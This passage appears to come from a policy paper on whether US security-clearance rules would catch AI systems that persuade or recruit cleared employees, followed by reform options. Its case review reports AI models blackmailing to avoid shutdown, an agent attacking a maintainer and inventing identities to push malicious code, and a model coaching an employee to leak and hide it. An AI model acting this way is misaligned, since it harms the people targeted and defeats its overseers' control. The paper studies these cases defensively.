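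Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts clear enough to classify, about 11 percent were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, and 29 percent cited users' rights. These percentages are rough because another AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. The campaigners were a tiny minority of ChatGPT's users and averaged almost ten posts per account.

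These people took up a model's cause, but no one has shown that the model asked them to. Both studies analyze users' public posts, not their private conversations with GPT-4o, so they cannot rule out that it encouraged some of them. The model's manner may also have led users to campaign for it without any request. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Most of the campaigners wanted to keep something they valued in their own lives, while the engineer who wrote the letter wants to protect the public.

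The best-known earlier case is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He said that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, and he did. He also published some of his conversations with it, and Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and later dismissed him. Lemoine knew that he was talking to software. His case is closer to the test case than any of the experiments because it involved a real employee, a request that he attributed to a chatbot, and a breach of duty. But there is little reason to think that LaMDA was pursuing anything when it produced fluent replies to his questions about its inner life.

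### Threats in simulated companies

People can be recruited through blackmail as well as persuasion. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests in which AI models used blackmail. The tests put models from several developers into fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. The highest blackmail rate for any model was 96 percent (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The models were typically trying to stop an engineer from shutting them down, and no real person was threatened.

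According to a later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this happened because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not prepare the model for situations in which it could use tools to act on its own. In the test, the model therefore treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. It behaved badly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

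The researchers then tried several remedies on an experimental model, measuring its average rate of misconduct in three staged scenarios. Training it on examples in which an AI refused a similar temptation cut the rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations produced the same improvement. In them, the AI advised a human user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

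The engineer is in that position at step 3. An assistant with this training should be more likely to talk her out of the delay than to propose it. But Kutasov and colleagues measured how the model behaved when it had to act itself, so the result doesn't show how it would advise a real user over several months.

The Jerusalem Post, citing Anthropic, reported that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in this test. That is progress, but Anthropic was testing its own products, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent.

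### Pressure on real software maintainers

Two other cases involved real people. Lynch and colleagues describe one in which an AI agent, running on software that gave it broad permissions, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

The other case took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's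 Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

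The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and deceiving people was one of the routes it found. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, although nobody had told it not to. AISI lists several reasons for caution:

- Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.
- The models had fewer safeguards than the versions that the public can use.
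- The evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The agent also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

Even with these caveats, the incident matters for the test case because the agent approached a maintainer, who decides which changes go into a piece of software, as the engineer does in part. The agent sought a decision from him and had little use for his secrets. However, it did not try to win him over to a cause, and its approach took days at most, since all of the misconduct took place between July 25 and 28.

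### Steering an employee toward a leak

The closest match to the test case is a simulation that Lynch and colleagues ran with a Claude Opus 4.5 model, which worked as an office assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic. The model found old test results suggesting that a new product was much less safe than the company was about to claim. It raised this with the responsible employee, then the team lead, then the company's leaders, who said they had looked into the matter and were confident in the result.

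The model accepted their decision at first. After the product's release, the responsible employee resigned and the old results disappeared. The model tried to email an outside audit team, but the company's systems blocked the message. Its written reasoning then listed the employees who might still act, among them a junior researcher who was "scared but possibly willing". Over the following days it sent her evidence she would not have found alone, described ways a person could get the information out, and promised to support her if she did. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. Finally, it helped her word a post to outside researchers to look like an innocent technical question, which she posted.

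This has most of the elements of steps 1 to 3: a cause that really does look good, a gradual approach, and a disguised breach of duty. Like the engineer, the junior researcher knew she was dealing with an AI. In another run of the same scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro told her to delete their conversation and not to admit her involvement, much like the request for silence at step 3. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused to give her its observations because that would have meant using her to pursue a matter it had agreed to drop.

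The junior researcher was not a real person, however. Another AI model played all the human characters from a detailed script. The script barred them from suggesting a leak, so the idea came from the model under test, but the scenario kept an outside channel visible. It is also unclear how common this conduct is. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count cases of coaching, because coaching consists of many steps that each look reasonable. They used a cruder measure, counting runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. This happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models, and never with Opus 4.5.

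### Staged tests and real recruitment

Sceptics can make a good case from the researchers' own caveats. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Some models suspect they are being tested. In a scenario about sabotaging an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this suspicion in 12 of 20 runs, and it also secretly sabotaged the work more often than any other model tested. If a model treats a scenario as fiction, its behaviour may reflect only its knowledge of how such stories usually go.

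Persuading people also differs from recruiting them. Participants in the persuasion experiments moved a slider or gave away part of a £1 bonus. None of them risked a job, deceived a colleague or violated a duty. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations, which change opinions best, were worse at getting people to take political action. On this evidence, an assistant could fully convince the engineer without getting her to delay anything.

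The objection about staging is strong against any claim about how often AI systems do these things, but weaker against the claim that they can. The two maintainers were real, and the false identities in the AISI incident appeared on a real public platform. The maintainer had to deal with the pressure however the agent interpreted the situation.

The objection about recruitment is harder to answer. Traditional recruiters also begin with agreement and small favors, as the Cubans did with Ana Montes, who started by agreeing to help with translations. Nobody has tested whether months of conversation with an AI system could lead a real person from there to full recruitment, and an ethics board would probably not approve the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion by strangers, and they point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. After several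 months the assistant is no longer a stranger to the engineer, which may make her easier to persuade than their participants were.

On balance, step 1 is realistic. Step 2 is plausible, since thousands of people have publicly campaigned for a model and writing to a legislator takes little more effort. Step 3 has happened only in simulation, with the doubtful exception of Lemoine, whose breach was his own idea as far as anyone knows. No one has observed a single AI system take a real person through all three steps.

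### What a clearance rule would have registered

The table supposes that the person on the receiving end in each case held a Top Secret clearance.

| Case | What the AI system sought | Did the person know it was an AI? | Would a clearance rule have registered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | Agreement, and small donations | The researchers did not say | No |
| GPT-4o campaigns | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown; users sought continued access | Yes | No |
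| Lemoine and LaMDA | A lawyer, by his account | Yes | Only his publication of confidential material |
| Blackmail tests | Its own continued operation | The person was fictional | The person's secret, under 16(e), but not the threat |
| Matplotlib incident | Acceptance of its code | Unclear | No |
| AISI incident | Approval of malicious code | No, it used false identities | Probably not |
| Simulated leak | Disclosure of confidential information | Yes, within the fiction | The leak, under Guideline K, but probably not the coaching |

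In every row where a rule applies, it applies to the person's secret or breach. The elicitation clause in SEAD 3 does not cover these attempts, because in most of them the AI system was not seeking protected information. The simulated leak did center on information, but the assistant already had it and tried to get an employee to pass it on.

In the AISI incident, the agent ran on the systems of a British government body, so under the foreign influence criterion the party behind the false identities was in a sense a foreign government. An American maintainer with a clearance would not have known that, so he would have had no duty to report a foreign contact. If an adjudicator learned of it later, 7(h) would not fit well, because no representative of Britain was acting to make him vulnerable. The institute did not want the contact and stopped it when it found out.

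None of these works describes a case in which an AI system recruited a clearance holder on its own behalf. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because the rules do not require clearance holders to report such an approach. A real case could easily have left no record unless the clearance holder broke a rule and somebody asked why.

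## Proposals for closing the gap

The government has five main ways to deal with recruiters that the present rules don't cover. It could rewrite Guideline B, widen the duty to report, restrict companion apps by country, vet the staff of AI companies, or leave vetting alone and rely on safeguards at work.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) has proposed the app restrictions, and ODNI's 2009 review went part of the way toward the first option. The wording of the other options is hypothetical, like the engineer, and is meant to show what each would do. The table gives the earliest step of the test case where each option would add to the present rules, assuming the facts become known.

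| Option | Assistant run by a US company | Assistant secretly run by a foreign service | Human of unknown nationality | US campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Guideline B | Step 1 | Step 1, without proof of the foreign service | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| Report requests to breach a duty | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| Ban or label apps by country | Nothing | Nothing, if the app passes as American | Nothing | Nothing |
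| Vet AI company staff | Nothing, unless an employee is steering the assistant | Possibly before step 1, if the service works through an employee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safeguards at work | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 3 |

### Extending Guideline B to any outside party

Deleting the word "foreign" from Guideline B would bring in the campaign group but not the assistant, because software would still not be a "person" or a "group". Guideline B would need two changes:

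- Wherever it refers to a foreign person, group, organization or government, it would refer to any outside party, "including an automated system".
- Condition 7(b), which covers a wish to help someone by providing information or technology, would also cover a wish to help by neglecting a duty.

ODNI's reviewers advised adjudicators in 2009 to consider attachments to social groups and "other entities" as well as to countries. They also recommended that investigators find out why a person's attachments had changed significantly. In the engineer's case, if an investigator learned that she had taken up software safety as a cause within a few months and asked her why, an honest answer would lead the investigator to the assistant. The reviewers also observed that new security problems had led to additional guidelines in the past, which made the adjudicator's job more complex. This is a good reason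 to amend Guideline B rather than add a fourteenth guideline on AI.

Under the new wording, an adjudicator who knew about the conversations could act at step 1, because an outside party has changed the engineer's mind about a matter close to her work and she has become more open to manipulation by that party. The adjudicator would not have to find out where a correspondent lived or who secretly owned the assistant.

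### Free speech and lawful advocacy

The rewritten guideline would also cover the engineer's pastor, union representative and husband, because they are all outside parties who might change her mind. An adjudicator would have to decide which influences were acceptable, and in practice would probably accept the ones he agreed with.

In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court rejected something similar when it struck down a law that barred members of certain Communist organizations from working in defense plants. The law applied to Eugene Robel, a machinist at a Seattle shipyard, however slight his part in the organization was. The Court held that this violated his right of association, but added that Congress could pass narrower laws to keep people out of sensitive defense posts if they would use those posts to disrupt production. That describes the engineer at step 3 but not at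 steps 1 and 2.

Someone who lost her clearance over her opinions might never get a court to examine the reasons. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance denial, and lower courts have mostly declined to review it too. The criteria therefore have to protect lawful advocacy explicitly, since judges are unlikely to add that protection later. Even a seldom-used rule could silence people. An engineer who thought she might lose her clearance for writing to a legislator would probably not write, and engineers like her know more about the software than most people who write such letters.

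Defenders of the change could answer the objection by applying Guideline B only when the outside party had sought a breach of duty. But Guideline B would then no longer cover steps 1 and 2, and Guideline E already covers the engineer's conduct at step 3. The narrow version would still help in one situation, where she refused to delay the software change but kept talking to the assistant every evening. She would have broken no rule, but she would still be listening to a recruiter that had already asked her for one breach. A version of 7(h) that was not limited to foreign countries would let her security officer tell her to stop, and she could keep her clearance if she complied.

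### What a screen for influence would find

To act at step 1, the government would have to find people like the engineer. She does not report the conversations and no record check reveals them, so the government would need some kind of screen. Because periodic reinvestigations have ended, it would have to screen existing holders through continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor" in the quarter that ended in June 2026, because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness.

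The calculation below is illustrative. In December 2024 David Cattler, then director of DCSA, told reporters that the agency had enrolled "roughly four million clearance holders" in continuous vetting, according to Defense One (2025). Suppose that recruiters of any kind have won over 40 of them, which is close to Herbig's estimate of how many Americans were spying in a typical year. Suppose also that a screen catches 80 percent of the recruits and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

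- Recruits found: 0.80 × 40 = 32
- Loyal people flagged: 0.01 × (4,000,000 − 40) ≈ 40,000
- Share of flagged people who are recruits: 32 ÷ 40,032 ≈ 0.08 percent, or about one in 1,250

The screen would also miss eight recruits.

The number of clearance holders depends on who counts as one. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives an exact government-wide count as of October 1, 2019, and separates people who had access to classified information from those who were only eligible for it. More recently, ClearanceJobs used Department of War data to put the eligible population at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the data include people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, and omit four intelligence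 agencies. The first problem probably makes the figure too high for this purpose, and the second makes it too low.

| Population | People | Loyal people flagged | Recruits among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible and with access, October 2019 | 2,949,756 | About 29,500 | One in 923 |
| Enrolled in continuous vetting, December 2024 | About 4,000,000 | About 40,000 | One in 1,251 |
| All eligible, October 2019 | 4,243,937 | About 42,400 | One in 1,327 |
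| All eligible, Department of War data, early fiscal 2026 | About 5,500,000 | About 55,000 | One in 1,720 |

The choice of population hardly matters, because loyal people vastly outnumber recruits in every row. The rate of false alarms matters far more. For half of the flagged people to be recruits, the screen could wrongly flag only about eight loyal people in a million.

Investigators would have to look into all 40,000 cases. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's inventory of continuous vetting alerts needing investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter that ended in June 2026. A single run of the screen would more than double that inventory. The FBI's Washington investigator spent four hours on Nidal Hasan and reached the wrong conclusion. At four hours each, the cases would take 160,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 people.

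A second, independent screen with the same error rates would leave a much more manageable list of about 400 loyal people and 26 recruits. But independence is hard to achieve. If both screens responded to heavy chatbot use, for example, the second would flag most of the same loyal people.

A screen for attachment to chatbots would disproportionately flag loyal people who live alone, are in mourning, or use a companion app as a kind of therapist. Because so many people use these apps, 1 percent may well be too low an estimate of the false alarm rate. Under SEAD 4 any doubt counts against the holder, so some of the people wrongly flagged would lose their clearances. If adjudicators could not tell recruits from the rest and revoked one clearance for every twenty people flagged, about 2,000 loyal people would lose their clearances, along with one or two recruits.

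Supporters of a screen could reply that a flag should lead only to a conversation, which would be reasonable if the criteria explicitly protected the person flagged. Guideline I already bars an adverse inference based solely on mental health counseling, and a similar sentence could bar one based solely on attachment to a lawful piece of software. ODNI's 2009 review proposed crediting people who had faced a conflict between two attachments and resolved it without creating a security risk. An engineer who had refused to delay the software change would have earned that credit.

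### Reporting requests to act

A duty to report particular requests would avoid most of these problems, because it would depend on what a recruiter did. Nobody would have to judge how strongly a clearance holder felt about an app.

The elicitation clause in SEAD 3 covers attempts to obtain protected information. ODNI could amend it to also cover any attempt by a person, an organization or an automated system "to bring about an act or omission that the covered individual knows would breach an official duty". ODNI would have to move the clause to section F so that it covered people in sensitive positions who never handle classified information. Section 117.8 would need the same words for contractors. The change would partly restore a requirement in the old industrial security manual to report efforts to compromise a cleared employee.

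Nothing would change at steps 1 and 2, because neither an argument about public safety nor a letter to a legislator is a breach of duty. At step 3 the engineer would have to report the request in all four versions of the test case, even if she refused it and did not know who was behind it.

The duty to report would work mainly through people other than the engineer. She wouldn't report the request herself, because by step 3 she agrees with the assistant, and one more rule will not stop a person who is about to deceive her employer. But an assistant that makes such requests to one cleared engineer may well make them to others, some of whom will not be persuaded. A report from any of them could warn the rest. It could also include a transcript, whereas a person who reports a human recruiter usually has to rely on memory.

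Over-reporting is the more serious objection. People often get bad advice at work. A tired colleague or a chatbot might suggest skipping a test to meet a deadline. If one clearance holder in a hundred reported such advice once a year, the government would receive about 40,000 reports, almost twice the number of suspicious contact reports that cleared contractors submitted in fiscal year 2025. Adjudicators already had a backlog of 12,000 cases in March 2026, according to ISOO minutes.

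The best answer is to require a report only when someone asks the holder both to commit a breach and to conceal it. A colleague who suggests skipping a test seldom asks the holder to keep it secret, but the assistant does so at step 3, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the simulated leak. This rule would miss a careful recruiter who leaves out the request for secrecy and trusts the holder to keep quiet anyway.

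Facility security officers could also filter out trivial reports, if they still see them. DCSA's new online platform is meant to let people report on themselves directly. At the March meeting, a member of the public complained that this would remove facility security officers from the process, although they help people file complete and accurate reports. ISOO recorded the question as awaiting an answer from DCSA. If the officers lose this role, a broader duty to report would send even trivial reports about chatbots straight to the government.

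### Banning or labeling companion apps by country

According to NewsUSA's summary, SCSP proposes that the government ban AI companions from countries of concern, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. App stores would have to label companion apps with where they were developed, and the government would publicize the risks. The proposal would not change SEAD 3 or SEAD 4.

A ban would protect a clearance holder who might otherwise confide in an openly Chinese-run companion. A label would help her choose, and if she ignored it, an adjudicator applying condition 7(i) could reasonably ask why. Neither would help in any version of the test case. The assistant in the main version is American, and the one that a foreign service secretly runs would be labeled "United States", which might even reassure her. A more useful label would also name the operator, the host and the language model.

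Users of a banned app could object that the government was deciding which conversations they may have. The Supreme Court considered a related question in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court based its decision on the government's concern about China's access to Americans' data, not on the opinions the app might spread. A ban on companion apps would therefore be on firmer legal ground if it were about stored confessions rather than persuasion, although persuasion is what influences the engineer.

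The government could answer much of this objection by applying the ban only to clearance holders, who already accept limits on travel and foreign contacts that other citizens do not. Those who had grown attached to an app before the ban would still need fair treatment. Losing a chatbot can be very distressing, as the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o showed, and a harsh rule would encourage some clearance holders to hide what they use. A grace period, with no penalty for anyone who reported the app and stopped using it, would be kinder and would give security officers better information.

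### Vetting staff at AI companies and data centers

People who build AI systems or run the data centers that host them usually need no clearance unless they do classified work. SEAD 3 and SEAD 4 do not apply to them, although a few could change what an assistant tells millions of users. Vetting them would require a new statute or new terms in government contracts.

Other industries offer precedents for vetting workers outside the clearance system. Laboratory staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens must pass an FBI security risk assessment, and nuclear power plants must check the background and psychological fitness of workers with unescorted access to sensitive areas. Most of these workers hold no clearance. Legislators have so far tended to regulate AI developers rather than their staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires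 large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders, but it leaves staff vetting to the companies.

In the test case, vetting the company's staff would matter only if one of them were behind the requests. It might expose an employee who worked for a foreign service or had secretly instructed the assistant to promote a cause, if his record gave any sign of it. If the assistant produced the requests without such instruction, there would be no disloyal employee for vetting to find.

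Applying the thirteen guidelines to AI companies would also leave the same gap there. An employee who works with an advanced model all day is more exposed to persuasion by an AI system than almost anyone else. The junior researcher in the simulated leak was in that position, and a clean record on debt, foreign contacts and drugs would not have shown how she would respond to such persuasion.

The main objection concerns fairness to foreign staff. AI companies employ many people who have close family abroad or are not US citizens. Nearly all the non-citizens would be ineligible, and citizens with relatives in China or Russia would face the "very heavy burden" that Harvey described. The companies would lose good engineers, and possibly the people most likely to notice a foreign recruitment attempt.

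In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed background checks on contractors' staff at a NASA laboratory, partly because the government was managing its own operations there. The government would have a weaker legal claim to question the employees of a company that sells chatbots to the public.

A lighter check would address much of this. The pathogen rules use a short list of disqualifying facts, such as serious crimes, instead of a general judgment about character and loyalty. A company could limit even that check to the few people who can alter a released model or its standing instructions. The check would also need to be fast. Investigations at the level used for Top Secret clearances took 82 days on average in the quarter that ended in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and the AI industry would not willingly wait that long for every new hire.

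### Safeguards at work

The last option would leave both directives as they are. The engineer's employer would instead make it hard for any one person to harm the software, whatever her reasons. The usual methods are to require approval from two people and to log who did what. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Many software teams already require a second programmer to review each change.

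The ordinary form of this rule would not stop the engineer, because the second reviewer examines only submitted changes and she submits nothing. A rule that covered her would require a second person's approval to postpone a scheduled change, and an automatic notice to a supervisor if a deadline passed without that approval. The log should record when she received the task and when she finished the code, because a finished change that sits unused for three weeks needs an explanation. These measures would alter a contractor's procedures or the terms of its contract, and the government could require them for the most important defense software first.

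Such a rule would reveal the delay at step 3 within days, even if the supervisor knew nothing about the assistant, the campaign group or the foreign service. It is the easiest option to defend on free speech grounds because it would not involve anyone's opinions or private conversations. Monitoring her work account is also intrusive, but it does not extend beyond work.

The rule is of little use unless the two people are independent. A foreign service would normally have to recruit the second engineer separately, at considerable risk. A popular assistant might already be talking to both engineers, and if it persuaded them that the change was dangerous, the second signature would be worthless. Employers could make this less likely by choosing the approver from outside the team. They should also not let an AI system act as the second approver, especially one built on the same model as the assistant.

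Logs would show nothing unusual from an insider as careful as Ana Montes. A safeguard that notifies only one supervisor can fail as supervision did in Jack Teixeira's unit, so it should also notify someone outside the unit.

Contractors must already report information that indicates a potential or actual insider threat, but in March 2026 ODNI's policy on sharing that information was still unsigned. According to the ISOO minutes, an industry representative complained that the policy had been in development for more than three years. ODNI's representative replied that the agencies had agreed on the final wording, after legal delays, and that the policy was close to reaching the Director for signature. Until agencies and contractors share these reports reliably, an engineer whose employer caught her delaying a change could move to another contractor, where her colleagues might not know to check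 her deadlines.
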